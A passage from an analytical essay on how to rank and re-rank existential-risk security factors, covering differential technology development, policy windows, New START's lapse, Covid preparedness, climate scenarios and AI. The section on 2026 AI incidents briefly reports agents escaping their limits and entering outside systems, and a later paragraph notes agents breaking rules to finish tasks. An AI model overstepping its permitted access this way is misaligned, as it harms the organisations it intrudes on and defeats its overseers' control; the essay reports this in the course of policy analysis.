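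*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, argues for prerequisites of this kind. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to a world with very advanced AI, published it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up the development of AI tools that help people foresee dangers, such as forecasting systems, and tools that help them cooperate, such as systems for checking that everyone keeps to a treaty. They also want tools for particular risks, such as screening that stops people from ordering the genetic material for a dangerous virus.

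Companies will build many of these tools anyway, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that outsiders may bring some of them forward by only a few weeks or months. They think this could still matter a great deal if a protective technology then arrives before the dangerous one it guards against. The benefit depends on how quickly harm follows the dangerous technology. If a new way of making viruses carried a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe until screening covered it, a six-month gap would add about 1 percentage point of risk, and closing half the gap would remove about half a point. But if somebody would use the method on the first day, screening that arrived a week later would be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

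One advantage of speeding up useful tools is that a group can often do it alone, for instance by collecting training data, whereas delaying a harmful technology may require wide agreement. But some of these tools might help a small group take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this area. That figure is a judgement that assumes fairly fast progress in AI.

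The same progress is a reason to put off other work. If AI will soon do a task cheaply, people can postpone it and spend the time on something AI won't be able to do for them.

#### Changing the order of technologies

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposal is close to an older idea called differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that those that reduce risk come before those that increase it. In their preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

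The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), names three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it can do, and substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk. Low-emission energy is a substitute, and it is the best evidence that the approach can work, because governments could support solar and wind power without first banning fossil fuels.

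Anyone who tries this has to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues conclude in *Differential technology development* that both are sometimes possible. Energy is a favourable case because it was clear which technologies emitted carbon. In biology, research meant for vaccines might also teach people how to make viruses more dangerous, so it can be hard to know whether to speed up a project or delay it.

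### What cannot be left until later

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss whether, if AI will eventually help with everything, people should work only on keeping it under control and leave other problems to AI. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes extremely fast. It could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

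MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon search much faster. They would also leave most preparation for advanced nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to learn the subject now.

Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control the more advanced AI that its opponents needed. Delaying such problems may help. For example, governments could agree not to send probes beyond the solar system for now, which would give them time to decide, with better advice, who should own what is there.

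Some opportunities close early because the first rules tend to last. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The last important space agreement has barely changed in nearly sixty years.

Human institutions are also slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn. A superintelligent adviser might write an excellent treaty in a second, but that wouldn't make a hundred parliaments ratify it faster. Rules often prevent civil servants who handle sensitive material from using the best AI systems, and changing those rules could take longer than building the next system.

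MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting case is a bargain that is possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of getting there first, its rival has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. Both might prefer a binding agreement to split the gains 80 to 20, since most people value a certain fifth of an enormous sum more than a one in five chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. They acknowledge that making such an agreement binding is very hard.

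### Whether one unsolved danger makes other work worthless

Most of this preparation is useful only if people keep control of AI. Someone who expects people to lose control could object that rules about space or weapons are a waste of effort, because an AI that took over would ignore them.

Work that is useful only if people stay in control loses value in proportion to the chance of a takeover. It loses 1% of its value if that chance is 1%, and 60% if it is 60%. Work that prevents a given fraction of takeovers is sixty times as valuable at 60% as at 1%, so its value relative to the first kind of work rises by a factor of about 150. People whose estimates differ this much should expect to disagree about what to pursue first, but even at 60%, work that depends on people staying in control keeps 40% of its value.

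A stronger form of the objection is that nobody can control superintelligent AI, so the only safe course is not to build it. Plans for living with a controlled superintelligence would then be useless. But a worldwide ban would need treaties, inspections and some trust between rival powers. These security factors take years to build, so on this view they should rank higher.

### Four questions

Someone choosing between factors can ask these questions in order:

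1. Will the chance expire? If it will, estimate the date and how much would be lost. A small opportunity that is about to close can come before a large one that isn't.
2. Does other work depend on it? If so, the real deadline may be earlier than it looks, because the other work needs time as well.
3. How long does it take? Subtracting this from the deadline gives the latest safe starting date. If the deadline is uncertain, the likely early dates matter more than the average.
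4. Will waiting teach us more? If there is time to spare, it may be better to keep the choice open, provided somebody is doing the research that would settle it.

Suppose governments will decide in five years whether to require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material. The negotiations take three years, so a campaign for strict rules must start within two. The campaign needs more specialists than there are, and training them takes two years, so the training has to begin now, even though it doesn't lower the risk by itself. An underground refuge might lower the risk more than the screening rules would, but it can wait if construction takes two years and can start in any year, and engineers expect a much better design soon. Waiting would mean having no refuge in the meantime.

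## Events that change priorities suddenly

A war, a pandemic or an accident can upset a schedule of priorities within weeks. The event might change the danger itself, what governments are willing to do about it, or what people believe. Each of these changes affects a different part of a factor's marginal value, and the effects can cancel out.

With logarithmic returns, the next dollar for a factor that already receives x dollars is worth k/x. Splitting k into importance, r, and tractability, t, gives

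value of the next dollar = r × t / x

A change in the danger alters r. A change in what is politically possible alters t, because the same campaign achieves more when governments want to act. A change in public belief alters x, because donors and governments fund what worries them. The numbers in the table are invented, and every quantity starts at 1.

| What the event does | r | t | x | Value of the next dollar |
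|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the danger | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Makes governments three times as responsive | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Alarms people into spending five times as much | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Does all of these | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the danger has doubled, but the next dollar is worth only a fifth more than before. The quantities also return to normal at different speeds. Two years later, governments might have lost interest, while the danger is still doubled and spending, though lower, is still twice its old level. The next dollar would then be worth the same as before the event.

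An event can also bring an evidential change, by showing that r or t was always higher or lower than people had thought.

### Why openings appear and close

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of sudden political openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly independently:

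- Problems: officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic.
- Policies: specialists develop proposals and argue about them for years, whether or not anyone in power is listening.
- Politics: elections, changes of personnel and shifts in the public mood alter what leaders are willing to do.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance of being adopted. Somebody then has to present an existing proposal as the answer to the problem. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. The window closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, when they try and fail, when the event drops out of the news, or when sympathetic officials leave. It also closes if nobody has a workable proposal ready.

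The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 created an opportunity for arms control that governments used well. Within ten months, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so they did not have to start from scratch after the crisis.

The economist Anthony Downs explained why public interest fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

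1. The problem exists and worries experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who also feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place.
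5. The problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that governments created during the second stage often survive.

The last stage matters most for security factors, because a burst of attention can do lasting good if it leaves behind an institution that can keep working without it.

Preparation is therefore more valuable than it seems in quiet years. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some event opens a one-year window, and that a finished proposal has a 30% chance of success in any window. A group that keeps its proposal ready has about a 26% chance of success within ten years. A group that takes two years to draft its proposal, and starts only after the event, will always miss the window.

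Kingdon and Downs were both writing about the United States, but international agreements need several governments to be willing at once. If three governments are each willing a fifth of the time, independently of one another, all three are willing at once less than 1% of the time. A shock that affects all three can improve those odds, but only if it pushes them in the same direction.

### Ukraine and the end of New START

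In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that a war between great powers in the 2020s seemed "almost unthinkable", though he thought one could happen later in the century. Russia invaded Ukraine two years after the book came out. By February 2024, he judged that the invasion had brought the nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. He pointed to the calls for a no-fly zone over Ukraine, which could have immediately led American and Russian forces to shoot at each other, and to the steps both countries took to raise their nuclear readiness. He thought the situation was less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, and the tension had already fallen from its peak.

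The invasion raised the chance that a nuclear war would start, and Ord also worried about how bad such a war would be. One reason he had not rated the existential risk from nuclear war higher was that nobody knew of a way for existing arsenals to cause extinction. Warhead numbers had been falling since 1986, but in 2024 he thought they would most likely start to rise, perhaps by a lot.

New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Ord says that Donald Trump had meant to let the treaty lapse in 2021, and that the incoming Biden administration saved it at the last minute. In Kingdon's terms, an election changed the politics stream. The extension lasted five years, and the treaty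 expired on 5 February 2026.

This time the politics stream did not change. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and said a new treaty should include China, which refused. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia wanted any wider treaty to cover Britain and France, and that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Neither surprise nor a lack of proposals explains the failure, because everyone had known the deadline for five years and a simple stopgap was available.

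No binding agreement had replaced the treaty by late November 2026. The United States and Russia did agree to reopen a high-level military channel that they had suspended in 2021. But DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that at the end of September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a successor should already have begun. Its spokesman expected the talks to take a long time.

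Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Reuters reports that they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the statement on nuclear war but said, "We need action on disarmament diplomacy."

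So far, the clearest growth is in China's arsenal. The Los Angeles Times puts it at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020, and Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 by 2030. For the United States and Russia, Fox News gave roughly 4,000 warheads each in February, and Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* gave more than 5,000 each in November. The difference is probably not a build-up, because higher totals usually include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Fox News also reported about 1,700 deployed warheads each, which is above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. These figures therefore don't show that either country has exceeded the old limits.

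The expiry may have changed less than the headlines suggested. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Only each side's statement that it was keeping to the limits remained. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that "we did lose something", because the treaty had provided a foundation for further agreements.

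Some of these changes raise the value of a donation and others lower it. Suppose the invasion and the loss of the treaty raised the relevant danger by half, while funding fell by a third after the MacArthur Foundation left the field. If governments were as willing to negotiate as before, the next dollar would be worth 2.25 times as much. If they were only a third as willing, it would be worth a quarter less than before. Their reluctance would do less harm to work that doesn't depend on a treaty, such as keeping military channels open. Ord also points out that success could now mean turning a dramatic rise in warheads into a mild one, which may matter more than speeding up a decline.

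### Covid-19 as a warning

Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, as an approaching asteroid might. Covid united people at first, but within a few months they had divided along the usual national and political lines. He concluded that anyone who wants to use such unity has only a few months to do so.

Biosecurity specialists had expected a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend too much on preparation after a pandemic and then lose interest. They planned to use the panic stage to get money for defences against many kinds of pandemic, not just a repeat of Covid, and to protect that money from later cuts. Ord reports that the panic stage never came. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

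American budget requests fit his account, because alarm about Covid did not make Congress willing to pay for protection against the next pandemic. In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to spend about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and its 2022 budget proposal asked for about $88 billion over five years. Congress had approved trillions of dollars for Covid relief, but it never approved a preparedness programme on either scale.

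International negotiations on pandemics have lasted longer than public attention to COVID-19. Members of the World Health Organization concluded a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but put off its hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reports that countries can't ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report, says a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with progress but no final text. Three more rounds will follow early in 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. Even if members meet that target, ratification will start more than seven years after the pandemic began.

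This may be evidence that the window closed too soon, since countries left the most contested part until public pressure had gone. It also supports Downs's point about what survives, because the negotiators kept meeting after most voters had stopped thinking about pandemics, and they may yet produce a useful agreement.

Covid also changed estimates of the danger, in both directions. The fastest previous vaccine had taken ten years to develop, and experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two, but several were ready within one. This was an encouraging sign of humanity's ability to respond, though health institutions performed poorly. Ord says credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Even a one in two chance that research caused such a disaster seems a strong reason to restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous,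 yet he found that this research was continuing much as before.

Some protective measures can win support without a recent crisis. Ord is enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air, through better filtration or germ-killing ultraviolet light, and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample to find unfamiliar pathogens. Clean air also prevents colds and flu, so an office or a school has a reason to pay for it in years without a pandemic. That makes it a safer investment than a stockpile that governments are likely to cut once the danger seems to have passed.

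### The AI incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training got past their limits and in some cases entered outside organisations' systems. Responses came quickly, but most required little of the companies.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after tightening its security, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A pause that short can give engineers time for repairs, but it hardly slows AI development. It also did not settle whether the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators said in October that they had found further weaknesses in the company's systems and had not verified its fixes.

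Outside auditing is one security factor that became easier to build. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. A week later, the president announced a new federal body for AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

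Work on the accord continued into December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six companies met on 3 December and set dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. In Downs's cycle, the costs become clear only in the third stage, which hasn't arrived. It may come when an auditor finds a fault that would delay a profitable product, and the company has to decide whether keeping a voluntary promise is worth the loss.

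Contact between the United States and China also became easier. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold regular talks, starting by November. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included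 this agreement, which will make it hard to hold either country to it.

Binding rules did not become much easier to adopt. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, and the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027. But Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

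The politics stream may still change, because the Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections. The new Congress could hold hearings and pass bills in 2027, though Trump could veto them. People who want binding rules have a reason to prepare detailed proposals now, even if the incidents of 2026 have left the news before Congress can vote.

It is also hard to know how much the incidents caused. Trump and Xi were already meeting repeatedly about trade, and the American and Chinese governments had other reasons to discuss AI. Companies may have preferred a voluntary accord to the regulation they feared. The incidents probably sped up the auditing commitments, because those address the failures directly, but there is less reason to think they sped up the diplomatic agreements.

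### Whether vivid events attract too much effort

People judge an event to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, a tendency that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. Other researchers have questioned how much driving increased, but the example shows how a reaction to a visible danger can expose people to a larger one.

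The disasters people remember are an especially poor guide to existential risks, because humanity survived them all. A country that prepares for another Covid may buy the wrong defences against an engineered virus. Specialists also lose years of training if they leave an important field whenever another one is in the news, and neither field keeps enough experienced people.

The objection assumes that effort follows attention, but it doesn't always. After Covid, pandemics received enormous attention, yet spending on future ones was weak. Charitable funding for nuclear security fell while the war in Ukraine was making nuclear danger more visible. Anyone who avoided these fields because they expected them to be crowded would have been wrong. It is better to check how much new money and how many new people have arrived.

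An event can also justify a temporary increase in work on a factor that doesn't warrant more in the long run. If a campaign is normally worth half as much per dollar as the best alternative, and an event makes it four times as effective for six months, it is worth twice as much as the alternative during those months. Hiring people on five-year contracts to do this work would be a mistake, because the advantage lasts only six months.

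### Did the event change the risk, or only its salience?

Salience is how prominent something is in people's minds. One way to separate it from risk is to ask how surprising the event was. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a dangerous world, with an existential risk of 4% this century, and a 60% chance to a safer one, with a risk of 1%. Their overall estimate is 2.2%. A serious accident then happens that had a 50% chance of occurring in the dangerous world and a 25% chance in the safer one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that they live in the dangerous world rises to

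(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 57%

Their estimate of the risk rises to about 2.7%, a real but modest change for an accident that might fill the news for months. If the accident had been equally likely in both worlds, the estimate should not have moved. People who wrote down their expectations beforehand will find this easier to judge.

The calculation covers only what the event reveals. If the event also damages a treaty, destroys a safeguard or makes leaders more hostile, the risk within each world changes too. The invasion of Ukraine did some of this, so it passes the test as a causal change. The expiry of New START mostly fails the test for anyone who assumed in 2024 that the treaty would lapse without a replacement, because their estimates already included that loss. The AI incidents mainly revealed what the systems could already do. People who had expected such failures should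 have changed their estimates less than people who had trusted the companies' controls.

Even a real change in risk may be too small to alter a ranking. Ord had rounded most of his original estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and in 2024 he thought none had moved that far. Doubling his figure for the direct risk from nuclear war would raise it from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, still far below his 3.3 for engineered pandemics. The contribution of great-power war as a risk factor could grow by more. If the events since 2022 raised it by half, from 1.7 points to about 2.5, the increase would be several times the one from doubling the direct risk.

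An event that draws attention to a danger without increasing it can still be worth acting on, because attention affects what governments will agree to. But the work should then be quick and leave something that lasts, such as a signed agreement, a funded agency or a legal duty to allow inspections. If the danger itself has risen, the factor keeps its new place in the ranking after attention fades, and slower work on it is still worth starting.

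## Gradual changes that are easy to miss

Two factors can also swap places in the ranking without any noticeable event. In the table, which uses invented figures, the next million dollars does more good on factor A at first. A then loses 10% of its value each year, perhaps because other funders are making the easiest gains. B gains 10% a year because the danger it guards against is growing.

| Year | Value of the next million on A | Value of the next million on B |
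|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

The values are equal when 10 × 0.9ᵗ = 4 × 1.1ᵗ, which gives t = ln(2.5)/ln(1.1/0.9) ≈ 4.6, so B overtakes A during the fifth year. A donor who keeps funding A out of habit does only 8% less good in year 5 than they would by funding B, but two thirds less by year 10.

An annual review might never catch this crossing, because each year's changes would be about 10%, far smaller than the errors in most estimates of marginal value. Reviewers could reasonably leave the order alone every time. They also couldn't date the crossing precisely. If B's starting value were really 2, for example, the crossing would come after eight years. But trends are often easier to check than levels, because an error that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the trend.

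### The climate reassessment

RCP8.5, the worst of the standard emissions pathways, dates from 2011 and stayed in use for several years after there was no longer a good case for it. By 2017 critics were asking whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow it, and in 2020 two climate researchers argued in *Nature* that people should stop treating it as the most likely future. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, kept a similar worst case. That pathway remained in the set that climate modellers share until 2026, when Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues replaced it in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, calling emissions that high "implausible".

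Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives three reasons for the change, all of which developed gradually: recent emissions have mostly followed a middle path, renewable energy has grown faster than expected as its cost fell, and governments have adopted some climate policy.

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) ran the old and new pathways through the same simple climate model. Warming by 2100 was 4.7°C in the old worst case and 3.3°C in the new one, which has about half the carbon dioxide emissions. The worst cases in the three previous generations of scenarios all gave between 4.6°C and 4.9°C.

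Ord treated the improved emissions outlook as a causal change, which now looks only partly right. Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that the pathway was already near the 90th percentile of futures without further climate policy when researchers chose it, though many people took it for business as usual. A fairer starting point is the average of those futures, about 3.5°C by 2100. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C, which is 1.7°C below RCP8.5. Roughly 0.7°C of that gap is real progress, and the other 1.0°C comes from correcting a mistaken view of where the world was heading.

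Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But crediting the whole 1.7°C to policy and technology overstates their effect by more than a factor of two, and may lead people to expect too much from further spending.

#### Why a narrower range lowers the extreme risk

Ord lowered his estimate of the existential risk from climate change partly because new evidence had narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The midpoint of the range rose slightly, but the risk fell because the highest values became much less likely.

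By a rough calculation, the new estimate cuts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C from about 7% to about 1%. The 7% comes from a lognormal curve fitted to the old range, and the 1% from one with a median of 3°C and a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C.

Newer studies suggest that some of this improvement may not last. Several of them use satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back into space. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025) describes a comparison of 37 climate models with these measurements. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C could not reproduce them, even after allowing for errors about air pollution. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) found that models with sensitivities of 3°C to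 5°C best matched the size of the imbalance. A conference abstract, *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), argues that natural cooling in recent decades had made earlier estimates of future warming too low.

Ruling out low climate sensitivities raises the average estimate of warming but provides little direct evidence about the extremes. If the whole curve moved up, extreme warming would become much more likely. Raising the median in the calculation from 3°C to 3.5°C, with the same relative spread, increases the chance of more than 6°C from about 1% to about 4%, which undoes nearly half the improvement.

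It is too early to replace the IPCC's range, which also draws on physical theory and past climates. The satellite record starts only in 2001, and Gyuleva and colleagues warn that estimates based on short recent trends are much more uncertain. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026), a preprint that relies on surface temperatures, gives a 66% range of about 2.2°C to 3.8°C, close to the IPCC's.

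Waiting for more data may not settle how sensitive the climate is. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) simulated what scientists could learn from future temperatures and ocean heat. It found that they could narrow the range by the middle of the century if the true sensitivity is low, but that a high sensitivity would remain uncertain after another 80 years of observations.

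#### Damage at a given temperature

Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage the warming does. His review covered changes in the first two. In the discussion, a reader pointed out that the outlook for the third had worsened, because the IPCC now expects severe impacts at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, in some cases by about a degree. The reader still thought the fall in expected warming mattered more. Ord accepted the point and said "mixed" might be a better summary for climate than "down". Another reader doubted that the IPCC had kept its definition of high risk constant between reports.

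Hausfather and colleagues confirm that the assessed risk at a given level of warming rose in all five of the IPCC's broad categories of concern. Those categories cover harms far short of existential catastrophe, so the increases don't show how much existential risk changed.

Very high warming also remains possible. Hausfather finds a one in four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 under current policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment", attach no probabilities to their pathways, and accept that the future could fall outside them.

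This dispute affects the ranking mainly through climate change's effect on other risks. Ord's range for climate change as a risk factor goes up to one percentage point, compared with 1.7 points for great-power war. His estimate of the direct risk from climate change is only 0.1 points.

### Skills lost through disuse

An institution can weaken while its budget, staff numbers and name stay the same. Ord mentions the hypothesis that health agencies lost their crisis skills this way before Covid. Suppose an agency replaces a tenth of its staff each year and no emergency comes. Only about 12% of the people who handled the last emergency will still be there after twenty years, and about 4% after thirty. The written plans may survive, but few people will remember which parts failed.

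The agency's total budget is then a misleading guide to neglectedness. A modest sum spent on realistic exercises could do a great deal of good, because so little of the existing money goes to maintaining the skills they train. A donor who sees a large, well-funded agency may miss this and conclude that the next dollar would achieve little.

Ord offers the hypothesis as something he has heard and gives no evidence for it. Other explanations fit the poor performance in 2020 just as well. The agencies might never have been as good as their reputation, or Covid might have been harder to contain than anything they had faced.

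Better evidence would come from:

- unannounced exercises, repeated over the years and scored in the same way, that time how long staff take to identify an unfamiliar disease and trace its spread;
- records of how many staff have worked in a real emergency;
- comparisons between agencies that faced an outbreak recently and similar ones that did not;
- files from earlier crises, which would show whether the agencies made the same mistakes then.

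If the hypothesis is right, performance should worsen as more years pass since the last emergency and recover after practice. South Korea, which struggled with an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, tested early and widely for Covid. That fits the hypothesis, but South Korea also changed its laws after 2015, so practice may not be the reason.

### Wider access to biotechnology

The danger from biotechnology can grow even if nobody becomes more malicious. People with less skill and simpler laboratories can soon repeat the latest breakthroughs, a process Ord calls democratisation. Very few people would want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that at least one of them would want to.

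Suppose that each person with the necessary ability has a one in a million chance per year of carrying out such an attack, independently of the others. With N such people, the yearly chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

This yearly chance is 0.1% for 1,000 people and 9.5% for 100,000. If the number of people grew by 25% a year, it would take about 21 years to rise from 1,000 to 100,000, and the yearly chance would never rise by more than about two percentage points in a single year.

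The same growth changes which security factors are useful. If only 1,000 people have the ability and all work in registered laboratories, vetting staff and inspecting the laboratories can cover everyone. If the number grows to 100,000 and only 5,000 work in registered laboratories, the same inspections reach one in twenty. Controls on the materials everyone needs then become relatively more valuable, as do defences such as clean air, which work no matter who made the virus.

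Ord expected language models to speed up this spread of ability by helping people learn to engineer and release pathogens, unless developers removed that knowledge from the models. He thought this would accelerate the existing trend rather than create a new kind of risk. AI could also shorten the time available to prepare for new discoveries. When Ord wrote his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins. The AI system AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million. Ord doesn't think this affects existential risk directly, but it shows how quickly biology can now advance.

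These arguments concern what people could learn, but making a dangerous virus also takes practical skill and equipment. If those remain hard to get, the number of people who can make such a virus will grow more slowly than the number who know the theory. A ranking of security factors should be based on how many people can make one.

### From game-playing agents to language models

The usual picture of dangerous AI changed over a few years. When Ord was writing *The Precipice*, the leading work towards general AI involved agents that played games such as Go and *StarCraft*. Developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and is rewarded for success. The agents learned to win however their opponents resisted, but learned nothing about human values. It was easy to imagine a more powerful version treating humanity as another opponent, and Ord's book emphasised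 this danger, as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had before him.

Language models learn mainly by predicting human writing. In 2024, Ord saw three consequences for the risk:

- They are not inherently agents, so the old scenario did not directly apply. Developers might even use a safe system that wasn't an agent to help control ones that were.
- They have read an enormous amount about what people value. The problem of giving AI this information had largely become the problem of making it care.
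- Their abilities might level off near the human level, because that is the level of the text they learn from.

Ord added that people could probably build powerful agents out of language models, and companies soon did. They gave the models tools such as web browsers and let them carry out long tasks. From late 2024, developers also relied much more on reinforcement learning, rewarding models for solving maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The systems that got past their limits in 2026 were agents of this kind.

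This weakens Ord's first point most. A language model still doesn't have to be an agent, but companies want systems that can act, so the distinction offers little protection unless governments or developers decide to limit agents. The third point is weaker too, since a system rewarded for correct answers could in principle find better answers than those in its training text. The second point still largely holds because the new agents start from human writing, though knowing what people want doesn't stop an agent from breaking a rule to finish its task.

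Teaching AI about human values mattered most for game-playing systems, but for language models that act, limiting what they can reach and checking what they do matters more. The shift to language models also made AI development easier for governments to watch, because training a leading model now takes vast computing power, which Ord says has made laboratories dependent on large companies. A few big companies and their data centres are easier to watch than many small research groups, although Ord worries that the same companies will push for riskier releases.

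Someone who ranked AI first throughout might have missed all of this, because AI's rank stayed the same while the best ways to reduce the risk changed.

### Maintenance and expansion

A factor's success also tends to lower its ranking, because further improvements usually add less when people are already better protected against a danger. But the value of expanding a factor is separate from the value of maintaining it. The first is how much strengthening the factor would further reduce total risk, and the second is how much risk would rise without its upkeep.

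Suppose a danger would add five percentage points to total risk without any protection, and a programme prevents 90% of it. Perfecting the programme would lower total risk by at most another 0.5 points, but ending it would raise total risk by 4.5. A funder who looks only at the room for improvement might move the money elsewhere and bring most of the danger back.

If upkeep costs $90 million a year and an extra $10 million would remove half the remaining danger, upkeep saves 0.05 points per million dollars and expansion saves 0.025. But 0.05 is an average. The first million cut from upkeep might do no harm, while a later cut could close the only laboratory able to identify a new virus. If a government will certainly fund the upkeep anyway, a donor who offers to fund it adds nothing.

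When safeguards work, the danger becomes less visible, which makes it harder to argue for maintaining them. Nuclear stockpiles had been falling for three decades when Ord wrote his book, and he had to remind people that nuclear weapons still existed.

Some gains need much less upkeep than others. Inspectors lose their skills and treaties expire, but engineers won't forget how to make cheap solar panels. This is partly why the new worst case for emissions is so much lower than the old one, even though it assumes governments abandon existing climate policies.

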